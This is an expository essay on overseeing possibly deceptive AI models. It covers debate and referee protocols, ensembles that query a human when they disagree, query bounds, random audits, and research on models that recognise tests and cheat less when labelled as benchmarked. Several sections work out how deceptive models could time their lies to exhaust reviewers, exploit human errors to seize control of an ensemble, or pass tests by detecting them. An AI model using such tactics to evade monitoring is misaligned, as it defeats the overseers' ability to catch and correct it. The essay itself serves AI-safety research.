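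### Using one human answer to settle thousands

The referee can also be a human who knows the right answer to any one case but doesn't have time to judge them all. Suppose an overseer has two programs that detect backdoors and wants to know which is more accurate. Measuring their error rates to within one percentage point would take on the order of 10,000 cases with known answers.

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) reduce the human's part to checking a single case. Two advisers, one of them honest, label all 10,000 cases. If they disagree anywhere, the human checks one disputed label, and the overseer then uses all the labels from the adviser that was right. Canetti and colleagues also give a protocol that picks the better of two programs when both make very few errors, but they show that in general the advisers may then need computing that grows exponentially with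 the size of the inputs.

This procedure assumes that the honest adviser never makes a mistake. Suppose it gets 100 of the 10,000 labels wrong. A liar could correct those 100 and give false labels for 100 others. If the human then checks one of the 200 disputed cases at random, the liar wins half the time. Deciding all 200 would be much safer and is still only a fiftieth of the human's original work.

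### Debates between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed extending this kind of refereeing to questions that depend on human judgement. Two AI models debate a question, and a human decides which model won. Debate relies on competition to give one of the models a reason to tell the truth.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the same halving as refereed delegation. The first debater claims that a long piece of reasoning supports its answer, and it describes the state of the reasoning at the halfway point. The second debater picks the half that it says contains an error. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step remains, and the human judges only that step. If human judgement is consistent, the number of judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is.

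One example is a model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract or law can cost millions of dollars, so somebody needs to check every passage, but having experts read every draft during training would be too expensive. In a debate, a second model finds the suspicious passage, so the expert reads only a few sentences.

Human judgement is often inconsistent, so another version has the first debater predict how people would answer. For example, a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning might leave out a study and predict that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the second debater objects, raters are asked about the study, and the first debater loses if their answers are too far from its prediction.

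The guarantee for this version depends on K, which measures how much small changes in the raters' answers can change the final conclusion. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the reasoning. The theorem is useful for showing this growth, but the protocol as published still collects about 20 million human answers on the disputed step when K is 1. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

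*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. Suppose a computation uses 1,024 logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The first debater writes down the output of every gate, and the second points to one that is wrong. The judge reads ten bits to get the gate's number, the same as the ten rounds of halving, and three more to check its output against its two inputs. For a computation with a million gates, the judge would need to read only about 23 bits.

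These small numbers depend on debaters having unlimited computing power, so that they can always find the wrong gate, and on the second debater trying to find it. After training, the 2023 design accepts the first debater's answer unless the second objects, without consulting a human. If both are copies of one deceptive model, the second may stay silent, so the debaters should not belong to the same fail-prone set.

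### When the honest model can't find the flaw

In refereed delegation, the honest server has run every step itself, so it can locate the other server's error. An honest debater, however, may face an argument that its opponent invented, and may detect that the argument is wrong without being able to locate the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. If the number is 8,633, the honest debater can point to the interval that contains 89, since 89 × 97 = 8,633. But if the number is the product of two enormous primes, no known method can find a factor in a reasonable time. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but neither can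 tell which interval contains a factor, so the honest debater has to guess and will usually lose.

Earlier experiments with debate also had this problem. The 2023 protocol avoids it by making the first debater write a complete argument that a human could check in full. For a program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. Many correct answers may have no such argument, or only one that is far too long to write.

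The 2025 protocol instead changes what the honest debater has to do. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then label a probability too high or too low and choose one of the smaller claims to break down further. It earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it gets the direction right. A human judges the last claim.

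Suppose the prover makes ten smaller claims, and both models know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can say that the main claim is false and that each smaller claim has a 90% chance of being true. The prover then has the harder task of finding a probability that is clearly wrong. If it picks a claim at random, that claim is probably true, and the estimator's 90% is off by only a tenth. If it splits that claim in the same way, the error falls to about a hundredth, so the prover no longer gains by hiding the flaw from everyone.

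The estimator can win against false arguments in general, with a limited amount more compute than the prover. But an honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do is stable with ρ = 4. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem.) The protocol may reject a correct argument that is not stable enough, so it gives up some liveness to keep safety.

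This is a serious limitation for an overseer worried about backdoors. "This program contains no backdoor" is true only if every part of the program is clean, so one wrong claim changes the conclusion. If the prover repeatedly splits a program of 1,024 parts in two, each split has ρ = 2, and ten levels of splitting reduce the guaranteed reward for a correct prover to 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. The estimator has to keep its errors smaller than that, and the computation it needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so it increases by a factor of more than four million. Having a model check all 1,024 parts would take less computation.

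Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover could supply many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one. This is sensible for ordinary bugs, but it would work much less well for a backdoor that opens only with a secret password, because the code would pass every ordinary test.

A human may be able to verify a stable conclusion without a debate, or even an honest model. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether debaters will have equal abilities and whether one will be truthful. They show that a single untrusted model can prove its result to a human if the result would stay the same after a small share of the human judgements behind it changed. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 judgements and would survive up to 50 wrong ones. To reach a false conclusion, a deceptive model would have to falsify more than 50, and a human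 who checked 60 at random would find at least one falsified judgement about 95% of the time. The model must also prove that it combined the judgements correctly.

Chen and colleagues note that this can't work for every question. If the result depends on every judgement, the human has to check them all. Confirming that there is no backdoor is again the difficult case, and an honest model that can find a backdoor if one exists is far more useful there than any number of random checks.

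The table compares these methods with the earlier limits for voting and agreement. For decisions that rest on a model's judgement, it assumes that honest models judge correctly.

| Type of question | Honest models needed | What is lost otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion that survives some wrong judgements, with human spot checks | None | Safety, if a few wrong judgements could change the conclusion |
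| Computation that a referee can check one step at a time | One, which the overseer need not identify | Safety: a false result can stand |
| Argument whose individual steps a human can judge | One that can find the flaw | Safety: a false argument can win |
| Approval of an action, with a human deciding disagreements | One, which the overseer need not identify | Safety: a bad action can pass unanimously |
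| Approval of an action by a known trusted model | One, which the overseer must identify | Safety: the overseer may rely on a deceptive model |
| Approval or risk score, with no human or outside check | A majority | Safety or liveness: deceptive models can pass bad actions or block good ones |
| Agreement among the models themselves, without signatures or without a known limit on message delays | More than two thirds | Safety or liveness: honest models can reach contradictory decisions or none |

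## How the timing of deception changes the number of human queries

An ensemble that needs unanimous approval and sends every disagreement to a human is safe as long as at least one model is honest, but reviewing the disagreements takes human time. Deceptive models can affect how much time it takes through strategic timing, which means choosing when to misbehave based on when they would be caught.

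Suppose n models make yes-or-no recommendations. One of them is always right, but nobody knows which. A program follows the models when they all agree. When they disagree, it queries a human and then drops every model that disagreed with the human. Assume for now that the human always answers correctly.

The right model is never removed. A disagreement means that at least one model was wrong, so every query exposes at least one, and after n − 1 queries only the right model can be left. With seven models, six of them deceptive, the human answers at most six queries, however many decisions the ensemble makes.

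If all six deceptive models lie about the same decision, one human answer exposes them all. If they lie in pairs, with each pair lying about a different decision, it takes three answers, and if each model lies about a different decision, it takes six. Models failing together is the worst case for a majority vote, but here it requires the fewest human answers.

### Trading queries for mistakes

An overseer could avoid queries by following the majority and finding out afterwards whether it was right. After each mistake, the program drops the models that were wrong, which are at least half of those remaining. The overseer therefore makes at most log₂ n mistakes, which is two with seven models and nine with a thousand.

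The most damaging timing is different under this rule. A model that lies alone achieves nothing because the others outvote it. If six of seven models are deceptive, they do the most harm by lying in blocks just large enough to win the vote. Four lie first and win, and after the program drops them, the other two outvote the one correct model.

Learning theorists have studied both extremes. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) considers a learner that must never give a wrong answer but may say "I don't know". In one example, a bar has a patron who starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs. If the owner makes a prediction only when all the remaining pairs agree, he will say "I don't know" at most 89 times, which is the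 n − 1 limit again.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) allow some of each in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. Let F(q, m) be the largest number of models that an overseer can handle with q queries and m mistakes. Without mistakes, F(q, 0) = q + 1. Without queries, F(0, m) = 2^(m+1) − 1. In between,

F(q, m) = F(q − 1, m) + F(q, m − 1) + 1.

The program follows the majority if the minority has at most F(q, m − 1) members, because the overseer can still handle that many models with one fewer mistake allowed if the minority turns out to be right. If the minority is larger, the program queries the human, and the answer removes at least F(q, m − 1) + 1 models. For a thousand models, this gives the following worst cases.

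| Mistakes allowed | Human queries needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 43 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 |

Allowing one mistake cuts the number of queries from 999 to 43. Although this would suit a spam filter very well, it is a terrible trade-off against deceptive models, because they choose which decision the mistake affects. If 999 deceptive models agree on one harmful action and only the right model objects, the program follows the majority, and the single permitted mistake falls on whichever decision the deceptive models valued most. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are discovered, but a hidden backdoor might not be.

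### When every dissent needs checking

An overseer who must avoid every mistake can't always save time by ignoring disagreements in which one model differs from all the others. In the comments on Michael Cohen's post introducing the imitation algorithm (published under the account name michaelcohen), Paul Christiano described a case in which this fails.

In the eight-model case, one model is right, seven are deceptive, and the ensemble makes one important decision a day for eight days. On one of those days, all seven deceptive models recommend the same catastrophic action, and only the right model objects. On each of the other days, a different deceptive model objects to a good action while the other seven models support it.

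Every day, the human at first sees seven models against one. The lone dissenter is wrong on seven days out of eight, but on the remaining day it is the only honest model. The human can't tell from the votes which day that is, so they have to check every dissent. If they had time to check only four days, chosen at random, they would miss the catastrophe half the time.

Christiano concluded that with N candidates, the human has to answer on all N decisions. Cohen agreed with the conclusion but replied that the days are not quite alike, because the early answers eliminate some of the deceptive models. With these eliminations counted, the human has to answer at most seven queries for eight models, and an average of 4.4 if the bad day is equally likely to be any of the eight.

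This case also tires the human reviewer, who might well fail to check the sixth objection carefully after five false alarms in a row.

If all N candidates start with equal weight, the right one has weight w = 1/N, so the number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/w. Cohen accepted that no method could do better in this case, but called the situation "pretty preposterous" for real candidates. Most candidates are bad at predicting, and Cohen expected a single ordinary paragraph to rule out at least half of those that start with more weight than the right one. If each answer keeps halving the number of remaining candidates, a right candidate with a starting weight of one in a million takes about 20 queries to find instead of a million.

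Christiano replied that this phase has to end if any deceptive candidates exist, since a competent one makes almost no ordinary errors. After that, the number of human queries depends on how much weight the deceptive candidates have compared with the correct one.

### Kosoy's bound

Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm in the same thread that covers both phases. It assumes yes-or-no decisions and candidates that each give a definite answer. The overseer needs two numbers: ε, an upper limit on the total prior weight of the deceptive candidates, and δ, the least weight that the right candidate could have. The overseer discards every candidate lighter than δ at the start. For each decision, the program then does the following:

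1. It adds up the weights of the remaining candidates on each side.
2. If one side leads by more than ε, or has no opposition, the program follows that side.
3. Otherwise it queries the human and drops every candidate that was wrong.

Cohen explained why a lead of more than ε is enough. The deceptive candidates have a total weight of at most ε, so even if all of them were on the winning side, that side would still be ahead without them. The program therefore gives the answer that the honest candidates would have given alone.

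A query happens only when the two sides are within ε of each other. While the total remaining weight is much larger than ε, the sides must be nearly equal, so each answer removes about half the weight. About log₂(1/ε) answers bring the total down to around ε. From then on, each answer removes at least one candidate, which weighs at least δ, so there can be only about ε/δ more. The total is roughly

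log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.001, this is 6.6 + 10, or about 17 queries. Tracking the weights exactly at each step gives an upper limit of 19. If all the candidates have equal weight, there are a thousand of them, and asking the human at every disagreement could take 999 queries.

For a small ensemble with equal weights, the rule matches the classic quorum, except that a human decides the cases that fall short. With seven models, at most two of them deceptive, a lead of more than two votes means at least five approvals, as the 3f + 1 design requires. In Christiano's hard case, where seven eighths of the weight is deceptive, the formula gives about seven queries, so the rule saves no queries.

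The saving depends on Kosoy's further assumption that any group of candidates with no deceptive ones in it is safe to follow. Kosoy's rule would send the backdoored program that passed by four votes to three to the human, since the lead is only one vote. But if only one of the five honest models had found the backdoor, the vote would have been six to one, and the program would have passed without a query, whereas a rule requiring unanimity would have sent it to the human.

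### When the ratio is large

The bound on human queries now depends on ε/δ. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because the right candidate might need 100 extra bits. At 2¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 10³⁰ queries, which would take a human answering one per second about 4 × 10²² years.

Kosoy conceded that the ratio could be very large and sketched a different way of assigning prior weights to lower it. Christiano found this approach frightening because an attacker could exploit any flaw in the weights. Kosoy thought that most flaws would affect the deceptive and correct candidates about equally, leaving the ratio much the same.

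Cohen had a different objection, that weight alone doesn't increase the number of queries. A single deceptive candidate with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the right one is still eliminated after one wrong answer. Christiano answered that anyone can lengthen a short program by adding arbitrary bits. If a deceptive program is 100 bits shorter than the right one, about 2¹⁰⁰ padded versions of it are at most as long as the right one. Cohen accepted this.

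But if the padding does nothing, the programs all behave identically, so they would lie at the same moment and a single human answer would remove them all. They require 2¹⁰⁰ queries only if the extra bits make each version lie at a different time. Christiano did mention that the added bits could be useful. The ratio therefore sets the worst-case number of queries, and the timing of the lies determines how close the actual number comes to it.

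The bound also assumes that the human always makes the same decision in the same situation. Christiano conjectured that for a human whose decisions vary at random, the number of queries would grow as

ε²/δ².

A ratio of 10 would then mean on the order of 100 queries, and a ratio of 1,000 would mean a million. So many are needed because a deceptive candidate no longer has to make a prediction that a single answer could refute. Suppose the human approves a certain kind of request half the time, and a deceptive candidate predicts 55%. It would take about 1,400 answers to cut its weight by a factor of a thousand relative to the correct candidate's. Neither of them offered a proof, and Cohen was wary of assuming that the simpler result would carry over, because probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity.

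### Would deceptive models spread out their lies?

Cohen argued that deceptive models have no individual reason to lie at separate moments. Spreading out the lies would be a public good for these models, because it would exhaust the human and all of them would benefit. But a model that lies at an unattractive moment gets caught and gains nothing from the human's later exhaustion. Each model would therefore pick the most valuable moment available to it, and many would pick the same one.

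The number of queries then can't exceed the number of moments when lying is worthwhile. The table shows the average number of queries if each deceptive model independently picks one of several equally attractive moments to lie.

| Attractive moments | Queries with 6 deceptive models | Queries with 1,000 deceptive models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 952 |

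Christiano replied that the most valuable moment to deceive stops being attractive if many models choose it. If the chance of discovery is 99.99% then and small at another moment, a competent model would choose the other moment. Cohen compared the deceptive models to competing firms, which cut prices until nobody makes a profit, even though all of them would prefer high prices. Christiano thought the comparison failed because the deceptive models are like firms that can choose among more countries than there are firms, and the best market would stop being the best if they all entered it.

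Christiano then argued that if an overseer will answer only a billion queries and faces a billion competent deceptive models, the overseer loses at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity for deception is worth. If the loss were smaller, one of the models would have made a mistake by overlooking a better opportunity that the overseer was not going to check.

Cohen answered that the overseer doesn't choose in advance when to check. The deceptive models move first, and any lie triggers a query as long as the right candidate is still in the set. A deceptive model can give up, or it can wait for others to lie and be caught first, and for the operators to eventually lose patience and quietly raise the threshold for keeping candidates, which could remove the right one. Cohen compared the models that lie first to soldiers in the front line, and asked which of them would volunteer.

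Evan Hubinger doubted that deceptive models would be so bad at cooperating. Cohen replied that the models act once and can't influence one another, so a model that defects benefits from the others' restraint as much as one that cooperates. Hubinger pointed out that a set of all possible candidates also includes models that cooperate unconditionally, and expected these to prevail eventually. Cohen thought they would do worse, like people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen while others eat it a little early.

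Hubinger also described a more dangerous form of cooperation, in which the deceptive candidates imitate the right one perfectly until the program no longer keeps it, and then all lie together. This is a threat only if the overseer sets α, the threshold for keeping candidates in Cohen's imitation algorithm, too high. Suppose there are ten billion candidates of equal weight and α is one in ten thousand. The program then keeps only 10,000 candidates, and the right one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If α is below one in ten billion, the program keeps them all, and the first joint lie triggers a query.

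Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that deceptive models might cooperate because they partly share goals. A model might prefer another deceptive model taking control to the experiment ending with nobody in control. Cohen thought few candidates would have this preference, since a world arranged by a random deceptive model would probably contain little that another one valued. That may hold for a vast collection of unrelated candidates, but it is less convincing for seven language models, some of which share a base model and could share a goal. Even so, copies with the same goal and the same input would tend to start deceiving at the same moment unless something, such as a random seed, made them behave differently.

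Cohen's argument is stronger if the human answers every query and nobody raises the threshold. Christiano's applies to overseers with a fixed budget, which most have. The dispute hardly matters for an ensemble of seven, because the difference is between one query and six, and an overseer can plan for six. It matters a great deal for methods that weigh millions of candidates.

### Random audits

Many organizations look for misconduct by checking a random sample of decisions. This works well against repeated misconduct. If a model lies b times and a human checks a share a of all decisions, the chance of catching at least one lie is

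1 − (1 − a)^b.

For a 99% chance, an overseer with 10,000 decisions would need roughly this many checks:

| Number of lies | Share of decisions to check | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 9,900 |
| 2 | 90% | 9,000 |
| 10 | 37% | 3,700 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 450 |

The first row covers a deceptive model that waits for one valuable opportunity. Random checks would have to cover nearly everything to stop it, whereas the seven-model ensemble needs at most six human queries. A check must also happen before the action to prevent harm, since a later one can only identify which model was deceptive.

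An overseer who can tell which decisions matter most should check those first. If the overseer has time for 100 checks and uses them on the 100 most dangerous decisions, one lie can do no more damage than the 101st most dangerous decision allows. This uses Christiano's point about the billionth-best opportunity to the overseer's advantage. The limit depends on ranking the decisions correctly, and a model may hide a backdoor in a change that looks trivial.

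If every model in the ensemble is deceptive and recommends the same bad action, the models don't disagree, so no human is queried, but an audit may still find the action. Auditing 1% of decisions has only a 1% chance of catching a single lie of this kind, but it is likely to catch models that lie this way repeatedly.

### When the human answers wrongly

So far the human has always been right. If the human instead gets 5% of answers wrong, the program drops the right model after the first wrong answer. Over 17 queries, the chance of this is

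1 − 0.95¹⁷ = 58%.

The risk of human error can be lower, because 17 queries is a worst case and fewer disagreements give the human fewer chances to err. The program would also drop the right model if that model made a mistake and the human corrected it.

If the human can answer wrongly, deceptive models can also gain by lying at different times. Suppose again that six of seven models are deceptive. If all six lie at once, the program queries the human once, with a 5% chance that the human sides with them. If each lies alone, there are up to six queries, and the chance of at least one wrong answer rises to 26%. If the human sides with a lone liar, the program drops all the other models because they disagreed with the liar, which then decides everything without further queries.

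This weakens Cohen's argument that no model would volunteer to lie at a quiet moment. If the human never erred, a model that lied alone would sacrifice itself for nothing, but if the human errs 5% of the time, the lie has a 5% chance of gaining complete control.

The obvious remedy is to ask several people about each case and take the majority answer. The table is for 17 queries, assuming each person independently has a 5% chance of error.

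| People asked per query | Total answers | Chance of dropping the right model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 58% |
| 3 | 51 | 12% |
| 5 | 85 | 2% |
| 7 | 119 | 0.3% |

Forgiving each model's first wrong answer is much less effective. Every deceptive model could then lie twice, which could double the number of queries to 34. The right model would still be eliminated 51% of the time.

The imitation algorithm uses a gentler method, reducing a model's weight after a wrong answer instead of dropping the model. If the human is right 95% of the time, each human answer shifts the odds between a right model and a wrong one by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. Three answers against a model reduce its odds by a factor of 6,859, so exposing a deceptive model takes about three answers instead of one. A mistaken human answer does limited harm because later answers can reverse its effect.

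All of these remedies need the errors to be independent, and they may not be. Every reviewer can miss a well-hidden backdoor, just as every model can get a hard question wrong. Deceptive models also choose which cases reach the human, so the error rate on those cases may be far above the average. At a 20% error rate, a single reviewer would eliminate the right model 98% of the time over 17 queries, and a majority of three would still do so 85% of the time. Answers that would eliminate most of the ensemble should be rare, and they are the ones that could leave a deceptive model in charge, so an overseer with limited staff should probably assign extra reviewers to them.

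### Models that suspect a test

Another way to save the human's time would be to plant test cases with known answers among the real ones and drop any model that fails. This works against strategic timing only if a deceptive model can't tell the tests from real work, and current models often suspect they are being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether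 it was being evaluated.

Suppose a deceptive model behaves well whenever it occurs to it that it might be in a test, and lies otherwise. Each planted test would then expose it 4% of the time, and an overseer would need 113 tests for a 99% chance of catching it. This estimate is rough, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it. The 4% figure also comes from a test, so we can't infer from it how often the model would have the same thought in ordinary use. If the thought were equally common there, the model would also pass up most real opportunities to lie, which would protect the overseer.

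Whether suspicion changes behaviour matters more, and the evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, an overseer who relied on an openly labelled test would underestimate this kind of cheating by a factor of about five.

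Anthropic, which makes both models, looked for the effect in Mythos 5.2's internal activations. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, a judge model linked a concrete choice by the audited model to its awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little or nothing about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An overseer therefore can't use the figure to correct a test result.

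Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the information was correct and in the other when it was false.

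This is reassuring about ordinary models, which do not seem to behave well only when tested. It is less reassuring about a deceptive model, which would try to work out what a test measures and then pass it.

Human queries avoid part of this problem because they arise from real decisions. A query occurs when a deceptive model acts on a real opportunity for deception and an honest model disagrees, so the overseer doesn't have to stage a convincing opportunity.
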